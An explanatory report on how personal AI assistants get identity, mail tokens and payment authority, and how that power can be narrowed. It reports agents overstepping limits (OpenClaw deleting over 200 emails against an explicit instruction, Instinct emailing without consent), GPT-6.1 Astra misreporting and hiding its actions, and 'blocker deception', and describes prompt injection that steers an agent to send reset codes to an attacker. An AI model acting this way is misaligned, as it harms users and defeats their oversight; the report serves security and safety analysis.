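# Identity, credentials and payment mandates delegated to personal AI assistants

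## What a personal assistant agent must be allowed to do

A personal assistant agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for one person by operating that person's accounts. It reads mail, signs in to websites, fills in forms, writes to people and pays for things, and it keeps working after the person closes the app. As of December 2026, OpenAI, Meta and a startup called Instinct all offer one. OpenAI's agents, called dots, generally required a $100-a-month subscription on personal accounts until 2 December 2026, when OpenAI opened them to its $20 plan, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier that the company expects to be enough for most people. Instinct has no app of its own, so users text it, phone it or forward it emails. It was still in early access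 on 28 September, according to Dotson in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation* (2026).

Each of these agents has its own computer in the cloud, so it can work for hours while nobody is watching. What it can do there depends mostly on what the user has given it access to. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, says a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Each connection involves three parties: the user, for whom the assistant acts; the provider, which runs the assistant; and the service, meaning the bank, shop, mail host or website on which the assistant acts.

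### Identity, access and spending power

An agent given a user's identity speaks in the user's name, and other people take its words as the user's own. The journalist Casey Newton tried one of OpenAI's Dots agents around the time of their launch. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that the dot declined a radio show's request because it clashed with Newton's schedule and, with permission, emailed Newton's speaking agent about another conflict. Neither action involved a payment, but the radio show received a refusal in Newton's name, and an agent able to send that refusal could as easily have accepted a contract.

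Access is the ability to read or change what an account holds. Reading and changing are worth separating, as some products do. In Muse, the user chooses whether the agent can only read mail or also send it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Instinct connects to American users' financial accounts through the data company Plaid, and this link is read-only, as PYMNTS reported in *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026). The agent can therefore use the link to explain where the month's money went, but not to move any of it.

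Spending power is the ability to commit the user's money. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link generates a single-use card number and hides the real card. Dots in the US can check out through ChatGPT Wallet, where the user approves every purchase, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

Tasks differ a good deal in how much of each they need. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises a dot that watches apartment listings, and one that notices a recently bought television on sale for $300 less and starts a refund request once the user approves. Set beside Newton's radio invitation, Instinct's financial conversations and an ordinary flight booking, the minimum requirements look roughly like this:

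| Task | Said in the user's name | Accounts read or changed | Money committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching apartment listings | Nothing | None, if the listings are public | None |
| Explaining household finances | Nothing | Bank accounts, read only | None |
| Claiming the television refund | A request to the shop | The receipt, and perhaps the shop account | None |
| Declining the radio invitation | One reply | Mail and calendar | None |
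| Booking a flight | The passenger's details | Calendar, and perhaps an airline account | The fare |

Only the flight requires permission to spend money. In principle, then, an assistant can do much useful work with little authority, but two complications mean it needs more in practice.

An agent that acts on its own initiative needs broader access than its errands themselves require. Claiming a refund requires access to only one receipt, but noticing that a refund is available requires reading the inbox continuously, since nobody can say in advance which message will be the receipt. Providers sell these agents largely on their ability to act before the user asks.

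One kind of authority can also turn into another. Many services send sign-in codes and password-reset links by email or text message. Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese interview feature with Instinct's founder, describes the agent reading verification codes and using the user's bank card to finish a task from end to end. An agent that can only read mail may therefore be able to get into a shop account and, if a card is stored there, spend the user's money. A list of permissions on a settings page can understate what the agent can do.

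### Credentials, tokens and delegation

Services control access with a few mechanisms that predate AI agents. Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorization determines what that person may do. A hotel clerk authenticates a guest by checking their passport, then authorizes them to enter room 412 and the gym by giving them a key card that opens only those rooms. A credential is any data that a service accepts as evidence of identity or authority, such as a password.

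An access token is a credential, issued by a service, that lets an application use part of an account without the user's password. The token's scope lists the actions it permits. For a mail account, the scope might include reading messages but not sending them. Mail and calendar services commonly issue these tokens through a standard procedure called OAuth.

Many websites offer no token, so the agent has to sign in as a person would. Since 2 December 2026, a ChatGPT dot can do this with the user's saved logins. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide based on OpenAI's help pages, a user of the password manager 1Password picks the saved login, checks the website's address and approves, and the login takes place without revealing the password to the AI model. Meta describes a similar arrangement, in which Muse uses stored passwords that are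 not revealed to it.

Hiding the password from the model prevents the model from leaking it, but does not limit what the agent can do once the site has let it in. Whoever enters a password generally gets all the access the user would have. The remaining limits come from the provider. OpenAI requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, "like changing a password or transferring money", and says it designed dots to ask before a payment or booking. These rules are sensible, but OpenAI's software enforces them, and a bank or shop cannot apply them itself if it cannot tell the dot from its customer.

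That last difficulty distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An agent impersonates its user when it uses the user's own credentials, so the service cannot tell them apart. It acts by delegation when its credential names both the user and the agent. A son who types his mother's password into her bank's website is impersonating her, even if she asked him to, and the bank's records will show only her. If he holds a power of attorney, he signs his own name on her behalf, and the records show both of them. Impersonation in this technical sense does not imply fraud, because the user may have agreed to it, as when a dot signs in with a saved password.

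The same act can also look different to different parties. When an agent sends an email with a token that the mail host issued to it by name, the host can see that an application sent the message, but the recipient sees the user's address and probably assumes that the user wrote it. Giving the agent its own address removes that ambiguity. Instinct already has its own phone number and mailbox, and Keverenge reports that dots will soon have email addresses that users can copy into a scheduling thread.

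### Permission in advance, and taking it back

Standing authority is permission given in advance for a whole class of actions. With a direct debit, for example, the customer agrees once and the electricity company collects every month. Approving a dot's sign-in has a similar effect, since the dot stays signed in until the session expires and the user doesn't have to approve each visit. Users can also choose whether a dot asks before opening new websites. Xcelcor recommends having it ask each time, and OpenAI advises against always allowing it.

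Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worried at launch that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex, at which point the approvals protect nobody. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and lets lower-risk ones proceed if the user has already authorized them. Users can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. A narrow standing permission like this may well protect a user better than frequent approval requests, though the article gives no data on how people respond to either.

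Revocation means withdrawing a credential or a recorded permission so that it no longer works, as when someone cancels a lost bank card. A dot's user can sign it out of sites by clearing the cookies in its cloud browser, and a Muse user can disconnect a service at any time.

Revocation stops future access but does not delete what the agent has already copied. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* describes a case from August 2026 in which Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product company, disconnected the assistant Instinct from her Google account, and it summarized her emails three hours later. Instinct no longer had access to the account, but it had kept copies of older messages for searching, the last of which reportedly predated the disconnection. A user who had just withdrawn permission could reasonably have expected those copies to be gone too. Dots raise a milder form of the problem.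 According to Xcelcor, users cannot currently view or delete individual dot memories, and turning off ChatGPT's memory stops further sharing without erasing what the dot already holds.

Even a user who manages all of these permissions carefully can lose control of the agent through prompt injection, in which text planted in material the agent reads makes it follow someone other than the user. An email might contain a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the latest bank statement to a stranger, and the assistant would use the user's own valid permissions to do so. OpenAI acknowledges that its defenses reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. Anyone who can get a message to the agent therefore has some chance of using whatever authority the user has given it.

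### How little power is enough, and whose power it is

How little authority can an assistant have and still be useful? When it acts in the user's name, does the authority it uses count as the user's or its own?

AI safety researchers care about what an assistant is allowed to do because one proposed safeguard is to limit an AI system's power, meaning the accounts it can change, the money it can move and the actions it can take without approval. This safeguard is attractive because it does not depend on knowing the system's real aims, which developers cannot yet establish reliably. Newsroom America notes that the day before OpenAI launched dots, it announced that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. An agent that can only read a calendar can do little damage, whether the fault lies in its training, a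 misunderstood request or a planted instruction.

The safeguard has little downside only if useful tasks need little power. If they need the whole inbox, a set of saved passwords and standing permission to spend, a tight limit removes most of what people are paying for, and a provider that keeps to it will lose customers to one that does not. The early evidence is mixed. Newton estimated that the dot did about two hours of work in exchange for 15 minutes of effort, mostly on reading, drafting and correspondence, though this is one tester's impression after limited use. But people evidently want agents that can spend money. Huxiu reported that by late September 2026 Instinct's users were buying through it at a rate of more than $1 billion a year, about half of it on travel.

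How much there is to worry about depends partly on whether the power an assistant uses is the user's or its own. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has a section headed "Dots are an extension of you". If that is literally true, an assistant adds no new power, because the user could always have sent the email or bought the ticket and now does so with less effort. This view has some merit, since the user connects the apps, chooses what the dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time, as OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains.

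But an extension of a person does not ordinarily act before the person has decided anything. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* mentions that Instinct sent an email for one tester without prior consent. The assistant had authority through the user's account, but the user had not decided to send the email. It is hard to call that an exercise of the user's power except in the legal sense, and even the law may not settle the question. Researchers have proposed formal measures of power, but this case already shows the practical difficulty that one person grants the authority, a company sets the rules for using it, and software picks when to use it.

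A provider may run the same model for all its users, so an error in that model, or a change the provider makes to it, can affect every account at once. Each user may have granted only modest permissions, such as reading some mail and making small purchases, but the provider or a widespread fault could cause a very large number of assistants to use those permissions in the same way. Together, those assistants would have more power than any single user had to delegate.

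## Access to email and calendars through scoped tokens

Assistants usually get into a mailbox with an access token, and the token's scope determines how much of the mailbox they can use. The system behind these tokens is OAuth 2.0, which Hardt set out as an internet standard in *OAuth 2.0* (2012). It was designed for ordinary web applications. The IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021) gives the typical example of a printing service that needs a user's photos from a photo-sharing site.

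An overly broad token scope matters much more for an assistant than for a printing service, because the assistant may end up doing anything the token permits, while the printing service's code uses it for only one predictable task.

### How an assistant gets its token

Suppose a user connects Gmail to ChatGPT. OpenAI has already registered ChatGPT with Google, which gave it a public client ID and a secret. The authorization-code flow then goes like this:

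1. **Request.** The user presses Connect, and OpenAI sends the user's browser to Google. The link contains the client ID, the scopes OpenAI wants and the address to which Google should return the browser. In current practice it also contains a hash of a random number that OpenAI has just generated and kept to itself.
2. **Consent screen.** The user signs in to Google directly, so OpenAI does not see the password. Google shows which application is asking and what it wants to do.
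3. **Code.** If the user agrees, Google sends the browser back to OpenAI with a short-lived authorization code that works only once.
4. **Access token.** OpenAI's server sends Google the code, the secret and the original random number. Google checks them and returns an access token, which OpenAI attaches to each request for mail.
5. **Refresh token.** Google's access tokens last about an hour. For longer access, Google also issues a refresh token, which OpenAI can exchange for new access tokens without involving the user.
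6. **Revocation.** The user disconnects the app, and the tokens stop working.

Google sends the code through the browser, rather than the access token itself, because another program or a server log might pick up whatever passes through. A thief who gets only the code cannot redeem it without the secret and the random number.

Google's consent screen can let a user grant some permissions and refuse others, so Google includes a step where the developer checks which scopes were granted. ChatGPT does not accept a partial grant. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, a user who sees an error about missing permissions has to go back and choose "Select all". The user can connect Calendar without Gmail, but cannot connect Gmail with fewer permissions than OpenAI requests.

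A refresh token lets an assistant keep its access to an account without asking the user for consent again. Google's *Using OAuth 2.0 for Web Server Applications* notes that an authorized application can keep using the account after the user has left. An assistant that watches for price drops overnight depends on this. The user sees the consent screen once, perhaps months before the assistant takes an important action.

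OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), written mainly for business customers, states that the company encrypts refresh tokens, keeps each access token in memory for little longer than the request that needs it, and never puts either into the model's input. An attacker who plants instructions in an email therefore has little chance of getting the model to reveal a token, but may still get the model to request the user's mail, in which case OpenAI's server attaches the token as usual.

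*Listing Authorizations*, part of a developer guide to OAuth 2.0, notes that the standard does not require services to let users revoke access. Google lets users do so on a page listing every application they have authorized. Removing an app there cancels its tokens whether or not the assistant's provider cooperates, while pressing Disconnect inside the assistant relies on the provider to cancel them. Either way, existing conversations and saved memories stay in ChatGPT until the user deletes them.

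### What Gmail's scopes permit

Google publishes fourteen Gmail scopes. Four are for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail next to the message the user has open. These are the other ten:

| Scope | Reading | Sending | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.labels` | No | No | See and edit labels |
| `gmail.metadata` | Labels and headers, not the body | No | None |
| `gmail.readonly` | All messages | No | View settings |
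| `gmail.send` | No | Yes | None |
| `gmail.compose` | Drafts | Yes | Create and edit drafts |
| `gmail.insert` | No | No | Add messages to the mailbox |
| `gmail.modify` | All messages | Yes | Change labels, move mail to the trash |
| `gmail.settings.basic` | No | No | Change settings and filters |
| `gmail.settings.sharing` | No | No | Change who can manage the mail (administrators only) |
| `mail.google.com` | All messages | Yes | Everything `gmail.modify` allows, plus permanent deletion |

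No Gmail scope lets an assistant draft replies for the user to review without also letting it send them. Google describes `gmail.compose` as covering both drafting and sending, and its reference page for the command that sends a finished draft lists that scope as sufficient. If a provider promises that its assistant only drafts, the limit exists only in the provider's software, and Google will not enforce it. The safest workaround is to grant `gmail.readonly` and have the assistant show its draft in its own app, from which the user can copy it.

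Microsoft, by contrast, separates `Mail.ReadWrite` from `Mail.Send`, so an application can in principle have permission to write drafts but not to send them. *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists both permissions for OpenAI's Outlook app. An organization's administrator can leave out a permission and disable the actions that depend on it.

No Gmail scope can limit access to a single sender or thread. The add-on scopes come closest, because they work only while the add-on is running or while the user is interacting with it. They suit a user who has a message open, but not an agent that has to work while the user is away.

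Providers request different scopes. OpenAI's *在 ChatGPT 中使用 Google 應用程式*, a Chinese-language help page, lists `gmail.modify` for Gmail and `calendar.events` for the calendar. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* reported the same two scopes in August 2026, when OpenAI began letting users connect several Google accounts at once. A person who adds a work account now gives one assistant this access to both mailboxes. xAI's *Gmail & Google Calendar* says that, as of May 2026, the basic connection for its assistant, Grok, is read-only, and that Grok requests more access only when an organization's administrators turn on its tools for writing or sending.

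This tiered design is better, but its writing and sending tiers overlap. xAI requests `gmail.modify` for drafts, trash and labels, and a separate `gmail.send` for sending, although Google's `gmail.modify` already permits sending. An organization that enables the writing tools but not the sending tools therefore still gives xAI a token that can send mail, and only xAI's own software prevents the token from being used that way.

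Some mailboxes have no scopes. Voorhees, in *OpenAI Adds iCloud Calendar and Mail Plugins and Dot Texting*, reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT's connection to Apple's iCloud mail and calendar requires an app-specific password, which the user generates for one application. The user can cancel it without changing the main password, which is an improvement on the password sharing that some finance apps have long relied on. However, the user cannot use it to let an application read mail without also letting it send mail.

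Calendars allow finer distinctions. Google's `calendar.freebusy` scope shows when someone is busy but not why. It would have been enough for the dot that declined Casey Newton's radio invitation, which only required checking that the slot was taken. ChatGPT's `calendar.events` scope exposes the entries themselves, including guests, locations and notes, and lets the agent create, change and delete them. The agent can also use it to contact people, because adding guests to an event can send each of them an invitation in the user's name.

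### The television refund, step by step

In OpenAI's example of the television that has dropped in price, the dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request "once you approve". If the user has connected Gmail and the shop takes such requests by email, the task needs the following:

| Step | Least authority that would do | Narrowest scope on offer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
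| Find what the user paid | Read one receipt | `gmail.readonly` | Every other message, old and new |
| Check the current price and the policy | None, if both are on public pages | None needed | None |
| Ask the user to approve | None, since this happens in ChatGPT | None needed | None |
| Request the refund | Send one message to the shop | `gmail.send` | Any message to anyone |
| Follow the reply | Read one thread until the shop answers | `gmail.readonly` | Every other message, with no end date |

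The task involves one receipt, one outgoing message and probably one or two replies. The narrowest combination of scopes that covers it lets the agent read the whole mailbox and send email to anyone for as long as the refresh token is valid.

Most of this excess comes from the scopes Google offers, since even a provider that chose among them as carefully as possible would get far more access than the refund requires. OpenAI's request for `gmail.modify` adds only the ability to relabel messages and put them in the trash, but an agent could use that ability to hide the shop's reply or a security warning from its user.

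Some of the excess is also hard to avoid, since a dot has to read the whole inbox to notice the price drop by itself. But it needs permission to send only after the user has approved a particular request to a particular shop. A provider could hold `gmail.readonly` continuously and request `gmail.send` only after that approval, without a refresh token, so that the power to send would lapse in about an hour. Each errand would then require an extra consent screen, which users might well find tiresome.

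The phrase "once you approve" describes a limit that OpenAI applies. Google cannot tell whether the user approved the refund request, and the token works either way. According to OpenAI's whitepaper, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm before it changes anything in an outside system, though administrators can use certain settings to allow broader use without asking each time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that the user can write and a separate check before the dot acts.

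OpenAI can already apply narrower limits than Google's scopes do. Eligible users can set up a task that starts when a new Gmail message arrives and add a condition on the sender or subject. The condition limits which messages start the task but does not narrow the Gmail scope. Business customers get a stronger tool called parameter constraints, which lets an administrator restrict email searches to approved senders, or outgoing mail to approved domains. OpenAI enforces these rules outside the model.

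A constraint of this kind would suit the television refund well. An injected instruction to forward bank statements to a stranger would fail even if it fooled the model, because the stranger's address would not be on the list. However, the whitepaper describes constraints as a control for enterprise administrators, and the person seeking the refund is an ordinary consumer. Constraints also depend on OpenAI to operate them properly, whereas a scope limited to the shop would restrict OpenAI as well as its model.

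### The mailbox as a route into other accounts

Much of the power in a mailbox comes from its use in signing in to other accounts. Services that email password-reset links and one-time sign-in codes in effect treat control of the mailbox as proof of identity.

An agent with a browser and permission to read mail can get into an account of this kind. It can open a shop's sign-in page, enter the user's email address, request a reset, open the link that arrives and choose a new password. The `gmail.readonly` scope is enough, because the agent only has to read the shop's email. Even `gmail.metadata`, which excludes message bodies, would be enough where a service puts the reset code in the subject line.

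OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product that it has since withdrawn, gives an example of this danger. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner by checking the user's calendar and recent emails. While researching, the agent comes across a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password-reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker's website. The restaurant task doesn't require reset codes, but the agent can get them because the token that lets it read the dinner invitation also lets it read every other message.

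The page advises users to enable only the apps a task needs and to avoid vague requests such as "Check my email and handle everything". This is sensible for an agent that starts when asked and stops when finished, but it fits dots less well because users can't know which apps a task will need before it comes up. The risk is real, since security researchers have already hijacked mail agents with planted text.

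If a ChatGPT account allows recovery by email, someone who gains control of the user's mailbox may also be able to take over that account, and with it every other app the user has connected. OpenAI offers people at higher risk of targeted hacking an optional setting called Advanced Account Security. According to SecurityWeek, it replaces recovery by email and text message with passkeys, recovery keys and physical security keys.

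Whether access to a mailbox also opens a user's other accounts depends on how those services verify logins. A bank that requires a passkey or a code from a separate device will not let anyone in with an email link alone, but an online shop with a stored card might. Users can reduce this risk by turning on a second factor that does not arrive by email. A mail host could also prevent applications the user has authorized from reading messages that contain login codes, but none of Gmail's published scopes makes that exception.

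The Outlook permissions that OpenAI lists include `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite`, which lets an application create rules that forward or redirect messages. If an agent creates a forwarding rule, by mistake or under attack, the rule is stored in the mailbox and can keep copying mail to an outside address after the user disconnects the agent, until somebody deletes it.

### Proposals for narrower credentials that name the agent

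Engineers have proposed fixes for scopes that are too broad and for tokens that carry too little information about who is acting. A Gmail token identifies the application, so Google can tell that a request came through ChatGPT. But Google cannot tell from the token whether the user asked for a particular message or an agent decided on its own to fetch it.

Token exchange addresses the identity problem. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, known as RFC 8693, describe how an application can present one token for the user and another for the party acting on the user's behalf, and receive a new token that names both. The contents of such a token might look like this:

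```
{
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "marias-dot@provider.example" },
  "scope": "mail.read"
}
```

`sub` is the subject, the user whose account it is, and `act` is the actor. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the new actor's entry can contain the earlier one, which records the chain. The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation, a distinction that also applies to signing in with saved passwords. An agent using a token without `act` can pass as Maria, while including `act` shows that somebody is acting for her.

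A mail host that received this token could log the agent's actions separately and treat them differently, for instance by refusing to show it password-reset messages. The actor claim alone does not limit access, so a named agent with a `gmail.modify` token can do just as much as an anonymous one. Companies already use token exchange inside their own systems and between cloud services, but Gmail's scopes have no counterpart to the actor claim.

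Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023) tackle breadth in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, or RFC 9396. In place of a fixed label such as `gmail.readonly`, the application sends a structured description of what it wants. Their main example is a payment, with the amount and the recipient spelled out, and signed mandates for agent purchases rest on a similar idea. For the television refund, a request could read:

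```
{
  "type": "mail_access",
  "actions": ["read", "reply"],
  "sender": "orders@tvshop.example",
  "expires": "2026-12-31"
}
```

The fields here are invented, because the standard leaves each service to define its own. Google would have to let applications request access by sender, then build the check and a consent screen that people understand. Some identity software supports rich requests, mainly for banking, but Gmail's published scopes are still fixed labels.

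Even if Google adopted detailed requests, they would help most once the errand is known. They would limit the refund correspondence to one shop, but the dot would still need broader access to discover the overpayment. Limiting access to a category of mail might be a workable compromise. Gmail already sorts confirmations, receipts and bills under a tab called Updates, so a permission to read only that mail seems technically feasible. However, the sorting makes mistakes, and some sign-in codes would probably end up there too.

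The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the only item on this list that consumer and business assistants already use widely. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. Its authorization rules build on OAuth. According to OpenAI's whitepaper, ChatGPT sets up a custom connection by registering with the tool's server, sending the user there to sign in, and collecting a token, which it then presents with every later request. The protocol also forbids a server from passing the token it received on to another service, so a token for one tool should not give access to another.

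MCP standardizes how the assistant requests access, but each server's developer decides how much to offer. A developer could build an MCP server for mail that keeps the broad Gmail token and gives the assistant only one tool, which finds receipts from a named shop. The assistant would then have roughly the access the refund requires. But the user would have to trust whoever runs the server, and OpenAI does not vet or certify custom MCP apps.

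OpenAI can also present a certificate that lets an MCP server confirm that a connection comes from ChatGPT. The certificate identifies the provider but not the user or a particular agent, and OpenAI tells server operators to keep checking tokens and scopes.

South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, go furthest toward a credential made for agents by proposing three linked tokens. The first establishes who the user is, the second describes the agent, including its identity and known limits, and the third, a delegation token, records that the user has authorized the agent to do certain things for a certain time. A shop that received all three could check that the user had authorized the agent before answering a refund request. South and colleagues also suggest using software to translate ordinary-language instructions, such as "only deal with the shop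 about the television", into formal access rules that a person can inspect.

The translation step is useful because few people will ever write access rules by hand, but it can also introduce errors. Somebody has to notice when the language model's rules allow more than the user meant, and a user who skims consent screens may skim these rules too. The design is still a proposal for mail, since neither Google's Gmail scopes nor the Microsoft permissions that ChatGPT requests include a delegation token.

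The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, judged in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that existing OAuth methods work reasonably well when one agent uses tools within a single organization's control. It said they fall short when agents work unattended or across organizations, as personal assistants routinely do, or when agents delegate to other agents. The Foundation also warned that asking for consent at every step will wear people out, a concern Meta's executives also had about Muse.

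In February 2026, the cybersecurity center at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The paper asked for comments on a possible demonstration project, with OAuth and MCP among the candidate standards. It concentrates on agents inside organizations, which is a sensible place to begin because a company can require its own systems to accept a new credential, whereas a household cannot require Google or a shop to do so.

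### Writing from the user's address or the agent's own

The email addresses that OpenAI plans to give dots are a simpler change because they need no new token standard. Copying a dot into a scheduling thread, as Keverenge described in December 2026, works roughly like a thread-level scope. The dot receives the messages in that conversation and nothing else from the mailbox. The other participants can see that it is there, and because the user added it, they have some evidence that it acts with permission. Removing it from the thread ends its access to later messages. People have used this method with human assistants for decades and need no consent screen to understand it.

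Forwarding can limit access by sender, which Gmail's scopes cannot. A user could set up a filter that forwards mail from the television shop to the dot, assuming OpenAI accepts such mail. The dot could then find the receipt without a token for the mailbox, and it would not see password-reset messages from other services. The filter has to exist before the receipt arrives, so this works only for shops the user thinks of in advance.

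Having its own email address also changes what the agent can achieve. Shops often recognize customers by their email address, so a refund request that looks routine from the buyer's address looks like attempted fraud from an unfamiliar one. The shop would need some proof of delegation, which South and colleagues' tokens would supply. Until shops accept such proof, a practical solution is for the user to write the first message and copy the dot in.

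Outlook already lets one person send mail on behalf of another through a delegated mailbox, and the recipient may see both names. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can send messages from or on behalf of a shared or delegated mailbox when the permissions allow it. The second name could tell recipients that the mailbox's owner did not write the message personally. But if ChatGPT works through a human assistant's account, the second name will be the human assistant's, and recipients can't tell from it that software wrote the text.

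A separate address has its own risks. Anyone who learns it can write to the agent directly, so attackers can easily send it planted instructions. It therefore matters whether the dot treats a stranger's message as information or as a request. An impostor could also register a similar address and claim to act for the user. An address on OpenAI's own domain would show that a message came through OpenAI, but not that the user wanted it sent.

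The address could also become an identity for the agent. If a dot can use it to open accounts with shops and airlines, the password reset links will go to a mailbox that OpenAI runs. The user would delegate less of their existing identity, but might be unable to recover the new accounts without OpenAI's help.

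## Assistants that misused the inbox by mistake or under attack

A mail host cannot check whether the user wanted a message sent or deleted, so an assistant with valid credentials can still do damage if it makes a mistake or someone tricks it.

### OpenClaw and Summer Yue's inbox

In early 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, as an email assistant. According to TechBriefly (2026), it performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue then connected her main inbox and asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails without her approval.

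Yue tried to stop it from her phone and couldn't. She wrote in a post on 23 February 2026, reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*, that she had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent tried to delete emails, while Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling the Mobile World Congress that Yue had lost her entire inbox. Of the three sources on the damage, TechBriefly gives the most specific figure.

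Yue's explanation was context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, including the user's instructions and everything the agent has read. When a long session reaches the limit, the software condenses the older text. Yue thought that her main inbox was large enough to trigger this, and that the condensed version left out her instruction to wait. She wasn't sure this was the full explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed something.

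If Yue is right, her weeks of testing could not have revealed the fault, because a small inbox would not have filled the model's context. Her instruction was clear enough, but it was only a sentence in that context, and no software outside the model enforced it.

The agent also had more access than it needed, because suggesting deletions requires reading mail but not changing it. On Gmail, a `gmail.readonly` token would have made the deletions impossible. Yue could have granted `gmail.modify` after reading the suggestions, which would have let the agent move messages to the trash, where she could have recovered them, but not delete them permanently.

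Her failed attempts to stop the agent are at least as worrying as the deletions. A stop command sent through a chat works only if the agent receives and obeys it. A user can cancel the agent's token at the mail host without the agent's cooperation, even from a phone, if the agent connected through OAuth and the user can find the right page under stress.

Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, first published on 3 September 2026, covers the model on which dots launched. OpenAI tested it and several earlier models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be finished safely. OpenAI ran the models with and without a confirmation policy (written instructions about when to stop and ask the user). The table shows how often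 GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
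| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-6 Astra took no destructive actions in the tests, a category that would include deleting Yue's emails. It did worst on transactions and data leaks. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke errors, so rates in everyday use are probably much lower.

Like Yue's instruction, the confirmation policy is only text that the model reads. It helped GPT-5.6 Sol a lot but GPT-6 Astra only a little, and it did not reduce GPT-6 Astra's data leaks. Reducing the remaining errors may require a better model or a check that does not depend on the model following instructions.

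### When the agent misreports what it did

Asking the user for approval is the most common check of that kind, but it works only if the user knows what they are approving. This is why OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra the day before launching dots matters for personal assistants. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

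OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorized scope of a task and one on reporting the actions it had taken, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking, and tried to hide what it had or had not done.

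Exceeding instructions is worse when the agent also misreports what it did, because the user then has no reason to check. If the agent reports honestly, the user can often undo the damage and withdraw a permission.

In the television refund example, the dot finds the price drop and asks, "Shall I request the $300 difference from the shop?" If the model wrote that question, a user who says yes has approved only the model's description of the email. The email itself might include a home address or accept store credit instead of cash. A better approval screen would show the recipient, the full text and any attachments, taken directly from the request that the software is about to send to the mail host, so that the model couldn't describe one message and send another.

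That fix doesn't cover claims about work that leaves no request to display. An assistant might say that it compared ten airlines and found the cheapest fare, and the user would have to repeat the search to check. In one test in its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gave models a task that normally requires a web search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the models failed to disclose this in their final answers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a separate set of coding tasks, chosen to elicit dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

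GPT-6 Astra was therefore a clear improvement, but the next version was worse. Jain, quoted in Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026), described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task runs into obstacles. A model trained to give up less easily may also be less likely to stop at the limits of its permission. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models OpenAI released in November took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) discusses this as "blocker deception".

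A user's permissions stay the same through all of these changes. Someone who connected Gmail to a dot in September granted a scope to OpenAI, and OpenAI can run a different model behind the same token in December without a new consent screen. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra and held it back. The user relied entirely on that decision, because the token would also have worked for that model.

### The confused deputy

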